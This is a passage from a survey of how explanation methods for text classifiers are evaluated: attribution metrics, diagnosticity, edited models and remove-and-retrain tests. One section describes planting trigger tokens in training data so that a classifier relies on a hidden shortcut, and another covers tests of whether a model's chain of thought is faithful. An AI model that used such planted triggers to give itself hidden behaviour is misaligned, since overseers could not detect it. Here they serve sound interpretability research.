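The gradient family accounts for six of the nine method versions, so chance alone would put it first in six of the nine settings on each property. It leads in more than six on human agreement and faithfulness, and in fewer on the other three properties. Its overall lead therefore depends on faithfulness and on human agreement, which measures plausibility.

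The other methods' success on confidence indication makes sense, because their scores come from changes in the classifier's output and so carry information about its confidence. On rationale consistency, no method leads in every case, and some margins are tiny. For the CNN on Movie Reviews, input times gradient scores 0.585 and LIME 0.584.

Choosing the method with the best average can also mean choosing one that does no better than chance on an individual test. On Movie Reviews with the Transformer, the L2 version of the simple gradient has the best average. Its faithfulness score is 49.05, compared with 49.26 for random word scores, and the difference is far smaller than the standard deviation of about 9 between seeds. Its dataset consistency is −0.043, the lowest of all the methods and below the random baseline's 0.127.

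Random scores are a problem for the battery too. On the same dataset and model, they have a higher average than four of the nine methods. With the CNN, they reach a rationale consistency of 0.426, perhaps because both distances depend on the length of the review. A meaningless explanation should score about zero, so part of the score in that setting does not measure the quality of the explanation.

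### Averaging or taking the length

How a token's values are combined into one score can matter more than the choice of method. On e-SNLI with the Transformer, input times gradient has an average score of 0.796 with the L2 norm and 0.364 with the mean, a gap of 0.43. LIME, the best method in that setting, scores only 0.013 higher than the L2 version. On faithfulness alone, where lower is better, the L2 version scores 37.05 and the mean version scores 56.98, slightly worse than random scores.

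Suppose input times gradient gives "dazzling" the values 3, −3, 1 and −1 in a four-dimensional embedding, and gives "the" the value 0.2 four times. The mean is 0 for "dazzling" and 0.2 for "the", so "the" ranks higher. The L2 norm is about 4.5 for "dazzling" and 0.4 for "the", which reverses the order.

Cancellation between positive and negative values seems a better explanation than Atanasova and colleagues' suggestion that averaging so many values smooths out the differences. The simple gradient averages just as many values, but its score in the same setting only falls from 0.781 to 0.772. Software for the simple gradient commonly takes absolute values before averaging, so nothing cancels.

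The mean version does badly overall but is sometimes the right choice. In a linear model, the sum of input times gradient over the dimensions is exactly what the token contributes to the output, and the mean ranks tokens in the same order as the sum. Unlike the L2 norm, the mean also keeps the sign, so it can separate words that support a class from words that count against it. The mean version of input times gradient has the best confidence indication for the CNN on Movie Reviews and tweets.

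### Why LIME won in ERASER

Both studies use e-SNLI and Movie Reviews, but their faithfulness results conflict. On e-SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness score in ERASER, where higher is better, was more than twice the gradient method's. In Atanasova and colleagues' test with the Transformer, where lower is better, LIME scored 48.1 and the best gradient version scored 37.05.

One difference is that ERASER deletes words, while Atanasova and colleagues replace them with a mask token. Another is that ERASER measures the fall in the predicted class's probability, while their test measures performance against the true labels. Performance changes only when a prediction changes. Suppose a classifier correctly gives two reviews a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and erasing each method's top words has these effects:

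| | First review | Second review | Average fall in probability | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.95 to 0.55 | 0.95 to 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Method B | 0.95 to 0.90 | 0.95 to 0.45 | 0.275 | 1 |

Method A wins if one measures probability, and method B wins if one measures performance. The words erased are the same in both tests.

The amount of text selected also affects the rankings. ERASER's shortest rationale is 1% of the text, about 8 tokens of an average film review. Atanasova and colleagues start at 10%, about 83 tokens, which is more than annotators marked on average, so a method gets little credit for ranking the few decisive words first. Half of their curve also covers texts with more than half of the words masked, where any classifier is likely to struggle.

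The classifiers also differ. Atanasova and colleagues used BERT without the LSTM that ERASER added, and they limited inputs to 512 tokens, which probably cut off much of the average film review.

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time between the two studies, but a later comparison suggests that the choice of test isn't the whole explanation. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) used Atanasova and colleagues' masking test on Movie Reviews with a different Transformer, XLM-RoBERTa. LIME came first with 0.488, ahead of the simple gradient with 0.501 (lower is better). All eight methods scored between 0.488 and 0.515, so the order may not mean much, but the simple gradient no longer had an advantage.

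### The weights decide the winner

Any average needs weights, and equal weights are a choice like any other. Suppose method A scores 0.8 on agreement with people and 0.4 on faithfulness, while method B scores 0.5 and 0.6. If $w$ is the weight on agreement, their averages are

$$A = 0.8w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 + 0.4w, \qquad B = 0.5w + 0.6(1-w) = 0.6 - 0.1w$$

A and B score the same when the weight on agreement, $w$, is 0.4. With equal weights, A scores higher, 0.60 to 0.55, but at $w = 0.3$, B scores higher, 0.57 to 0.52.

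This can happen without anyone openly changing the weights. If a researcher adds a second faithfulness test that gives the same scores as the first, and again weights all the tests equally, faithfulness now counts for two-thirds of the average. B then wins by 0.57 to 0.53, although the new test added no information.

Dhaini and colleagues' results show the same problem with real methods. They applied eight methods and nine scores to the full Movie Reviews dataset: four for faithfulness, two for complexity and three for plausibility. The complexity scores reward explanations that concentrate on few words. Dhaini and colleagues concluded that no method excels at everything and that users should choose according to the property they need. They didn't combine the nine scores, but one can do so from their table in several reasonable ways:

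| Way of combining the scores | Winner |
|---|---|
| Average rank on the four faithfulness scores | Simple gradient |
| Average rank on the two complexity scores | Integrated Gradients |
| Average rank on the three plausibility scores | SHAP |
| Average rank on all nine scores | Guided backpropagation |
| Average of all nine scores, each rescaled from 0 (worst method) to 1 (best) | SHAP |

SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values, wins the last comparison because it is well ahead on plausibility, and rescaling, unlike ranking, preserves the size of that lead. Guided backpropagation has the best average rank without coming first on any of the nine scores. It never ranks below sixth, which could make it a safe default, but many of the gaps that determine its ranks are too small to matter. On token F1, for example, the second- and eighth-placed methods differ by less than 0.005.

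Dhaini and colleagues say the most faithful method is DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input. But in their table, DeepLIFT leads on only one of the four faithfulness scores, while the simple gradient leads on two.

Including faulty measures in an average also makes it less reliable. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations of models trained on tabular data and checked which measures detected the damage. Measures of complexity and sparseness scored the damaged explanations better than the intact ones. These measures are computed without using the model, so they can give a good score to a simple explanation that is wrong. Averaging them with a good faithfulness test would give a worse result than the test alone.

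Methods are also harder to compare when researchers train on the tests. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022) includes a later system that uses faithfulness, dataset consistency and confidence indication as extra training signals for producing explanations. This is a sensible use of the measures, but it gives the system an advantage on those three tests, so an average that includes them would be a poor way to compare it with LIME.

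Running several tests is still useful because they can reveal weaknesses that one test misses. If one method beats another on every test, it will also have the better weighted average, whatever positive weights are used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using diverse tests and reporting where they disagree, which preserves information that averaging loses.

### Whether the gradient result held

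Toolkits have made such comparisons much easier. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) combines gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP with three faithfulness and three plausibility scores. On ten posts from a hate-speech dataset, SHAP gave the most faithful explanations overall and the gradient gave the most plausible ones. Ten posts are far too few to establish which method is best, and the researchers present the result only as a demonstration.

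Even the faithfulness scores can disagree, as they do for the single-sentence example "Great movie for a great nap!" Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input has the highest correlation, 0.52, with the effects of removing one word at a time. But it has the worst possible sufficiency score, 1.00, and a comprehensiveness of zero. SHAP has the best comprehensiveness (0.41) and sufficiency (0.09), and would rank first in most averages.

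Software support also affects which methods get compared. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, wanted to test five families of methods on DeBERTa-v3, a more recent Transformer. They reviewed current toolkits, found none that natively supported all five, and had to write their own implementations. A team relying on the native methods of any one toolkit would have had to leave out at least one family.

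The largest recent comparison contradicts the 2020 result. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 methods with 17 measures on eight datasets of scanned documents. Two of the four models, BERT and RoBERTa, use only text, while the other two also use the page layout or image. The simple gradient, input times gradient, guided backpropagation and DeepLIFT ranked lowest on most measures. Occlusion did best overall, and raw attention weights and Integrated Gradients also did well.

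In Saifullah and colleagues' average ranking for faithfulness, attention came second, behind occlusion. This is surprising because attention came last on comprehensiveness on every dataset in ERASER.

Several features of the study probably hurt the basic gradient methods or helped occlusion. Saifullah and colleagues add up a token's values over the embedding dimensions, which ranks single-token words the same way as the mean. For input times gradient, this is the version that did badly in 2020, so the study doesn't test the L2 versions that won. Their occlusion also covers eight tokens at a time instead of one, which may help it find redundant words that are close together. The tests also replace missing words with the same neutral values that the explanation methods use. This is consistent, but it favors methods such as occlusion, which score tokens by making the same kind of replacement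 as the tests.

They handle the averages more carefully than the earlier analysis did. They rank the methods within each combination of dataset and model, average the ranks, and test whether the differences are statistically significant. Many of the differences are not. Two of the measures, infidelity and monotonicity, barely distinguished between the methods. Five of the faithfulness measures correlated strongly with one another, so a simple average over measures would count nearly the same test five times.

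*LIME-LLM* (2026) also reports evidence against a general gradient advantage, this time in agreement with human annotators. The method replaces LIME's random deletions with fluent rewrites. On SST-2 film-review sentences, its area under the ROC curve was 0.681, compared with 0.665 for Integrated Gradients. Precision-recall scores showed a trade-off, because the rewrites change whole phrases while gradient methods pick out single words, as the annotators often did.

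None of these later studies repeats the 2020 experiment or compares the mean with the L2 norm, so the narrower finding that input times gradient does better with the L2 norm on those three tasks may well hold. The broader claim that gradient methods are best overall has not held up across newer models and different sets of tests. In the largest of the later comparisons, the gradient method with the best record is Integrated Gradients, which Atanasova and colleagues left out, while the simpler ones they recommended are near the bottom.

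## The view that tests can be checked and the best one used

Averaging the results of several tests gives a bad test as much weight as a good one. Some researchers would rather find out which tests are good and ignore the others. They can check a test by measuring how often it ranks the better of two explanations higher, but this requires pairs for which they already know which explanation is better, and such pairs are hard to find.

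### Agreement with other explanation methods

A popular shortcut is to judge an explanation method by how well it agrees with established ones. In 2019 Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not explanation, because attention weights ranked words differently from a gradient method and from leaving out one word at a time. Other researchers then modified the attention mechanism, found that it agreed better with methods such as Integrated Gradients, and reported this as a gain in faithfulness.

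Neely and colleagues checked whether the established explanation methods agree with one another. They compared LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, attention, and two methods that approximate Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They applied these methods to two kinds of classifier, a BiLSTM, which reads text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. For each kind, they explained predictions on 500 test examples from each of five datasets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs.

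Their measure of agreement was Kendall's $\tau$. A text of $n$ tokens has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of tokens. If two methods put $C$ of these pairs in the same order and $D$ in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Excluding attention and pairs in which one method builds on the other, the average was 0.43 on the BiLSTM and only 0.11 on DistilBERT. If there are no ties, two methods order a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the token pairs the same way, which is 71% for the BiLSTM and 55% for DistilBERT, the latter close to the 50% expected by chance. Even Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, average about 0.09 on DistilBERT.

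Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) conclude in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a fuller account of these experiments, that no method can serve as the standard for the rest. If the established methods don't agree with each other, it is unreasonable to demand that attention agree with them. There may also be no single ideal ranking of words. For example, when two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, it is unclear which should rank first.

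They also argue that $\tau$ can be low even when the highlights look alike. In one film-review sentence, nearly every method highlights "technically", but the average correlation is 0.01 because most pairs consist of two unimportant words. Suppose two methods agree on the top two words of a 20-word sentence and order the other 18 at random. Only the 37 of 190 pairs that include a top word are sure to match, so $\tau$ averages about 0.19, even though a reader who sees only the top two words would see no difference between the methods.

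High agreement isn't good evidence either. The strongest correlations on DistilBERT, roughly 0.4 to 0.6, are between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP and between DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP. In each pair the second method builds on the first, so it would share the first one's faults.

Neely and colleagues recommend asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the particular use, instead of relying on agreement, and perhaps adding tests like those of Atanasova and colleagues. Asking people would measure plausibility, and adding the tests still leaves open which of them to trust when they conflict.

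### Real explanations against random ones

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, start with an example in which two tests rank the same explanations differently. They used four methods to explain a convolutional network's prediction for the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", then ranked the explanations by ERASER's sufficiency and by a decision-flip test. The decision-flip test deletes tokens in order of importance until the predicted class changes, and records the share deleted. A smaller share is better.

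| Method | Rank on sufficiency | Rank on the decision-flip test |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 1 |
| Word omission | 1 | 4 |
| Simple gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 2 |

Word omission is a form of occlusion that deletes each word instead of blanking it. Word omission and LIME swap first and last place between the two tests, although both tests aim to measure faithfulness.

To decide which test deserves more trust, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a test prefers the more faithful of two explanations. Let $u \succ v$ mean that explanation $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and let $u \succ_F v$ mean that test $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Then

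$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

A perfect test has a diagnosticity of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5.

Nobody can be certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so diagnosticity is measured on pairs in which $u$ is very likely the more faithful one. If that probability is above $1 - \varepsilon$ for every pair, the measured diagnosticity differs from the true value by less than $\varepsilon$. Less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs can be in the wrong order, and even if the test behaves completely differently on those pairs, they can shift the result by no more than their share.

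In each pair, $v$ gives every token a random score between 0 and 1. The other explanation, $u$, comes from LIME, word omission, the simple gradient or Integrated Gradients, and the last two each have a mean and an L2 version. Chan and colleagues made 8,000 pairs for each combination of classifier and dataset. The classifiers were BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), and the datasets were film-review sentences (SST), full film reviews (IMDB) and news articles (AG).

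They scored six tests:

- **Comprehensiveness** and **sufficiency** are ERASER's averaged versions.
- **Decision flip by fraction of tokens** is the flip test from the example.
- **Decision flip by single token** deletes only the top token and gives 1 if the predicted class changes and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Correlation** deletes one token at a time and checks whether the higher-scoring tokens leave a lower probability behind.
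- **Monotonicity** adds the tokens back from least to most important and correlates their scores with the resulting probabilities.

The table gives average diagnosticity over the three datasets and the average number of classifier runs needed per explanation.

| Test | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
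| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Decision flip, fraction of tokens | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Decision flip, single token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which were already popular. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* describes them as by far the most widely used tests of their kind. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) still uses both, along with infidelity and a deletion test.

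However, comprehensiveness has the highest diagnosticity in only three of the six combinations of dataset and classifier, and monotonicity has the highest in the other three. Some of these differences are too large to be due to chance. For the CNN on IMDB, monotonicity scores 77.1% and comprehensiveness 73.5%, while the standard error of a score near 75% is about half a percentage point with 8,000 pairs. The stronger argument for comprehensiveness is that it takes less computation, since monotonicity needs about 193 runs for an average IMDB review.

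The single-token test's result is only 8.1% mainly because ties count as failures. Deleting one word rarely changes the predicted class, so both explanations usually score 0 and the test picks neither. Breaking every tie with a coin toss would raise the result to at most 54%, which is still poor. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* also proves that occlusion gets the best possible score on this test, so a developer who relies on the test has in effect already chosen occlusion.

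### What beating random scores leaves open

None of the 48,000 pairs contains two real methods. A developer choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients already expects both to beat random scores and wants to know which is better. A test can perfectly distinguish real methods from random scores and still be useless for comparing two real methods. The four-feature model that Shanklin and colleagues used for their proof shows how. Suppose one method selects features 2 and 3, another selects features 3 and 4, and a random explanation selects features 1 and 4.

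| Source of the rationale | Features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | 2 and 3 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Second method | 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Random scores | 1 and 4 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Both tests rank both methods above the random explanation, so each test has a diagnosticity of 100% on these pairs. But the first method scores better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness. High diagnosticity therefore can't resolve conflicts like the one Chan and colleagues started from, where LIME and word omission swapped ranks.

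Errors in the labels are a lesser worry. Chan and colleagues presume that $\varepsilon$ is small but do not measure it, and some versions of real methods are poor. Atanasova and colleagues found that one, the mean version of input times gradient, did slightly worse than random scores in one setting. If two of the six versions in the pairs were no better than random, about one pair in six would be in the wrong order. A test that chose the better method 90% of the time would then score $0.9 \times \frac{5}{6} + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.767$. But these errors would move every test's score towards 50% without changing the order of the tests, provided the mislabelled pairs are about as easy to judge as the others.

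A bias towards certain methods would be more serious. LIME and word omission, which produced a third of the explanations labelled faithful, delete words, as comprehensiveness does. Comprehensiveness may therefore beat the other tests partly because it gives higher scores to explanations made by deleting words.

Shanklin and colleagues object on different grounds. They argue that showing how reliable a test is does not establish that it measures the right thing. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who used methods from psychometrics to check the reliability of tests of image explanations and found that those tests do not all measure the same notion of fidelity.

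Supporters of checking can accept this and still use diagnosticity to reject bad tests. A test that can't distinguish LIME from noise is unlikely to help much in comparing LIME with Integrated Gradients. To do more than reject bad tests, supporters need better tests, or pairs of explanations that are harder to rank than a real one and a random one.

### Erasing tokens in proportion to their scores

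*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) tried to improve the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests, which treat every word in a rationale alike. If one method gives "dazzling" a score of 0.9 and "delight" 0.6, and another does the reverse, both produce the same two-word rationale and get the same result. The tests also delete whole words, which produces texts unlike those the classifier learned from.

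Their remedy is to erase part of each token by setting random elements of its embedding $x_i$ to zero:

$$x'_i = x_i \odot e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is a list of ones and zeros as long as the token's embedding, and $\odot$ multiplies the two element by element. If the explanation gives the token a score of $a_i$, each element of $e_i$ is 1 with probability $a_i$ for soft sufficiency and with probability $1 - a_i$ for soft comprehensiveness. With a score of 0.9, "dazzling" keeps about 90% of its embedding in the first test and about 10% in the second. Both tests apply this to every token, so nobody has to choose a rationale length.

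They also rescale the results by the effect of blanking the entire text. If the classifier's probability for a review falls from 0.90 to 0.50 when every embedding is set to zero, erasing text can normally lower it by at most 0.40. A comprehensiveness of 0.35 becomes 0.35/0.40, or 0.875, and a sufficiency of 0.10 becomes 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 0.75. Higher scores are then better on both measures.

Zhao and Aletras measured diagnosticity with five methods: attention, attention multiplied by its gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. They used BERT or a related Transformer for each of four datasets and compared every explanation with a random one, without sampling. In the table, "hard" means deleting whole tokens.

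| Dataset | Hard comprehensiveness | Soft comprehensiveness | Hard sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | **0.467** |
| Evidence Inference (abstracts only) | 0.315 | **0.628** | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG | 0.416 | **0.649** | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | **0.527** |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions do better on average and in six of the eight comparisons. But soft comprehensiveness is the best test on two datasets, and soft sufficiency is the best on the other two.

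More surprisingly, three of the four averages are below 0.5, so a coin toss would have picked out the real explanation more often. On SST with BERT, hard comprehensiveness has a diagnosticity of 0.409, whereas Chan and colleagues had measured 0.754 for the same test, dataset and type of classifier. The rescaling may account for some of the difference. It counts any rise in probability as zero, which can create ties, and ties count as failures. The choice of methods may matter more. None of the five methods here deletes words to compute its scores, as LIME and word omission do. If comprehensiveness had benefited from its resemblance to those two methods, we would expect its diagnosticity to drop without them. No experiment has separated the two possible causes.

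Zhao and Aletras suggest that real methods often highlight the same word several times, along with the uninformative words next to it, while random scores pick a more varied set. In one medical abstract about the drug aliskiren, the rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.853 for random words and 0.813 for the words DeepLIFT picked. But if random words can carry more of the information that a classifier uses, then some of the pairs have the wrong label, and low diagnosticity no longer shows that the test is bad.

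Zhao and Aletras found that the diagnosticity of the hard tests also tends to fall as rationales get longer, because a long random selection includes enough of the important words to score well too. On MultiRC, rationales covering 30% of the text get higher faithfulness scores than those covering 20%, but the test distinguishes them less reliably from random ones. This is a reason to give the shorter lengths in ERASER's average more weight than the 50% length.

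Changing the test also changed the ranking of the methods. When methods are ranked by how often they beat random scores on comprehensiveness, Integrated Gradients comes first with the hard version (0.428) and DeepLIFT fourth (0.372). With the soft version, DeepLIFT comes first (0.561) and Integrated Gradients fourth (0.516). DeepLIFT's lead with the soft version comes entirely from SST. On each of the other three datasets, all five methods score within about 0.02 of one another, so the improved test hardly separates them.

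This may be because the soft scores partly measure how large a method's token scores are. An explanation that gives every token the maximum score of 1 leaves the text intact in the sufficiency test and blanks it completely in the comprehensiveness test. It therefore gets a perfect 1 on both, even though it doesn't distinguish the words that matter from the rest. ERASER prevents the equivalent problem by giving every method the same number of tokens. The soft tests need a similar safeguard, such as scaling all scores to the same total. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports both the hard and soft versions and divides each by the result for random scores, but that doesn't correct for a difference in scale between the method and the random baseline.

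### Planting a cue that the model must use

A different approach is to build a classifier for which the right explanation is known. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They took random reviews, inserted a made-up token such as "#0" or "#1" at a random place in each, and set the label by the token alone. Adding these examples made the training data 20% larger. A classifier trained on the mixture learns to predict the label from the token when it is present and from the review's other words when it isn't.

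They used three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, a token affects the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. The last two resemble real shortcuts such as "3 out of 10", where the "3" means nothing on its own and the order of the numbers matters.

Two checks confirmed that the classifiers relied on the cue. The classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time on test texts that all contained a cue. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

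Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the cue's tokens were in each method's top-ranked tokens, using the top one for the single-token cue and the top two for the others. They did this for BERT and an LSTM on three datasets: SST, IMDB and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover all nine combinations of dataset and cue. A score of 1 means the method always found the whole cue.

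| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient, L2 | **0.98** | 0.61 |
| Simple gradient, mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Input times gradient | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.44 | **0.88** |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The best method depends on the classifier. For BERT, the simple gradient with the L2 norm is nearly perfect, which supports what Atanasova and colleagues found for Transformers. On the LSTM, the gradient usually finds one token of a two-token cue and misses the other. LIME never comes first in the table but does well on both classifiers. ERASER's classifiers also contained an LSTM, which may partly explain why LIME beat the gradient there.

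The complexity of the cue also matters. Input times gradient finds every single-token cue on the LSTM, but on IMDB its score falls to 0.35 when the cue needs a second token for context. A developer who had tested only single-token cues would trust the method far too much.

Taking the plain mean of a token's gradient values instead of their L2 norm cuts the average for BERT from 0.98 to 0.42. An L1 norm, which adds up absolute values, works as well as L2, which is further evidence that the mean does worse because positive and negative values cancel. Bastings and colleagues point out that another group used mean versions and found single-token shortcuts in SST only 12–13% of the time. Those results reflect the averaging more than gradient methods in general.

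The classifiers used here to compare methods could also be used to check the tests, but not every test would pass. When the order of "#0" and "#1" decides the label, the classifier needs both tokens, just as the earlier one needed both words in "never dull". If a rationale contained "#0" but not "#1", only sufficiency would detect the omission. If either of two tokens were enough to decide the label, only comprehensiveness would detect that one was missing. So even when the true explanation is known, the better test depends on how the classifier combines its evidence, and a developer usually doesn't know that.

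Another limit of planted cues is that they decide the label completely, whereas ordinary classifiers combine many weaker signs. A method that finds a single decisive token may do worse on ordinary classifiers. The results also come from only one training run per classifier. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) tests a large language model with a more natural cue, actors' names that go with positive or negative film reviews. It traces how the model processes the names and builds a new attribution method on the attention heads involved. This method separates the names from other words better than existing methods do, which is encouraging, but its designers had studied the same shortcut before they built it.

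### Editing the model so that the right explanation is known

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) check tests against known answers. Their approach, causal diagnosticity, keeps Chan and colleagues' definition of diagnosticity but replaces the random explanation with a sensible one that is true of a different model.

Suppose researchers edit one copy of a language model to encode Berlin as the capital of France, and another copy to encode London. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France. The explanation "because Berlin is the capital of France" is faithful only to the first copy, so a good test applied to that copy should score it above the same explanation with London. Both explanations are fluent and equally false, so the test can't distinguish them by fluency or factual accuracy.

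The explanations here are sentences, not token scores, so the tests are different from ERASER's. Most apply to a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Four of them alter this reasoning and watch the answer:

- **Early answering** cuts the reasoning short.
- **Filler tokens** replaces it with dots.
- **Adding mistakes** inserts errors.
- **Paraphrasing** rewords it, which should leave the answer alone if the reasoning is faithful.

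A fifth test, CC-SHAP, checks whether the input words that matter for the answer also matter for the explanation. Zaman and Srivastava tried these tests on four tasks with two models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). The table shows which test did best for each combination of task and model.

| Task | Best test, Qwen | Best test, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Checking facts | Filler tokens (0.824) | CC-SHAP (0.598) |
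| Completing analogies | Adding mistakes (0.580) | CC-SHAP (0.939) |
| Counting objects | Paraphrasing (0.609) | Paraphrasing (0.581) |
| Reasoning in several steps | Filler tokens (0.515) | Adding mistakes (0.550) |

Four tests each score highest in two of the eight combinations of task and model. The same test scores highest for both models only on counting. The best test for one model can be worse than chance for the other. Filler tokens falls from 0.824 to 0.280 on fact-checking, and CC-SHAP falls from 0.939 to 0.318 on analogies. Paraphrasing is the most consistent test, scoring above 0.5 in all eight combinations, but significantly so in only five. No test does significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning.

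The edits are not fully reliable either. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. The models nearly always did so for fact-checking but did so less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the new facts contradicted well-known ones. The 0.939 for CC-SHAP comes from the analogy task, where the labels are most doubtful.

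In the main experiments, an "edit" is a new fact placed in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava repeated three tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, a technique that changes the model's parameters, and report that the tests' scores correlate at 0.90 or more between the two ways of editing. Most of that agreement comes from two tests for explanations written after the answer, which score close to zero with both methods. For the remaining tests, the correlation on fact-checking works out at about −0.4. Filler tokens, the best test on fact-checking when facts are placed in the prompt, drops from 0.824 to 0.459 with MEMIT. Scores also vary by task in larger models. With 72 billion parameters, paraphrasing scores 0.936 on counting but 0.396 on analogies.

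These results show that a test's diagnosticity in one setting is a poor guide to its diagnosticity in another, even when the unfaithful explanations are much better than random scores. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to find the best test once and use it everywhere. The results can't show how comprehensiveness would perform on edited models.

### Tests that record only a changed decision

Tests that register only a change in the model's answer do badly on both token scores and written explanations. For token scores, the two decision-flip tests had the lowest average diagnosticity on the CNN, and the single-token version was also far behind on BERT. For written explanations, Zaman and Srivastava compared two versions of each of the four tests that alter the reasoning, one recording whether the answer changed and the other recording how far its probability moved. The second version was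 better in all 16 comparisons on Qwen, often by a wide margin. On fact-checking, the filler-token test scored 0.008 with the first version and 0.824 with the second, and the early-answering test scored 0.030 and 0.752.

Much of the gain comes from removing ties, but ties are a defect in a test meant to choose between two explanations. The masking test of Atanasova and colleagues can also produce ties on a single text, although it can still compare methods over a large test set, where some predictions will change.

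Tests that use probabilities can also differ in scale. Sun computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency from the logarithm of the probability, which gives more weight to texts where the model was unsure, as dividing by the original probability also does. None of these comparisons of tests includes both scales, so no one has yet measured which has the higher diagnosticity.

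## Whether deleting words measures the explanation or the damage

Supporters of all three views rely on erasure tests for evidence about faithfulness. But texts with words missing are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the classifier learned from. When the probability falls, the cause may be the lost evidence or the damage to the text.

Damage can also favour one explanation over another. Take the invented review, "The film is a dazzling delight from start to finish." Deleting "dazzling" leaves a normal sentence, but deleting "delight" leaves the ungrammatical "The film is a dazzling from start to finish." Even if the classifier treated both words as equally strong evidence, deleting "delight" might lower the probability more. A method that ranked "delight" first would then get a better comprehensiveness score. Equal damage across methods would make the scores wrong without changing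 the ranking, so damage matters for ERASER's comparison only if it differs between methods.

### Retraining after the removal

One way to separate the two effects is to train a new model on inputs with the same parts missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) did this for image classifiers in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). For each explanation method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with an average value, trained new networks from scratch, and measured their accuracy.

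Much of the usual fall in accuracy came from damage to the input. The original network classified 76.68% of ImageNet images correctly, but only 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced. A network retrained on such images classified 63.53% correctly, so retraining cut the fall from about 76 points to about 13.

Retraining also changed which methods appeared to work. The simple gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to find important pixels when the model was not retrained, but after retraining, removing their top-ranked pixels hurt accuracy less than removing random ones on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine gradients from several noisy copies of an image, did far better than random.

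An experiment with artificial data shows how an ordinary erasure test can mislead. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information about the label, and Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features without retraining the model, but when they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

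In ROAR, the new network may rely on a substitute for what was removed. The pattern of gaps can also reveal the correct label, as Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) point out in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. ROAR's results on images may not carry over to text, since neighbouring pixels are probably more redundant than neighbouring words.

### Human rationales and the empty text

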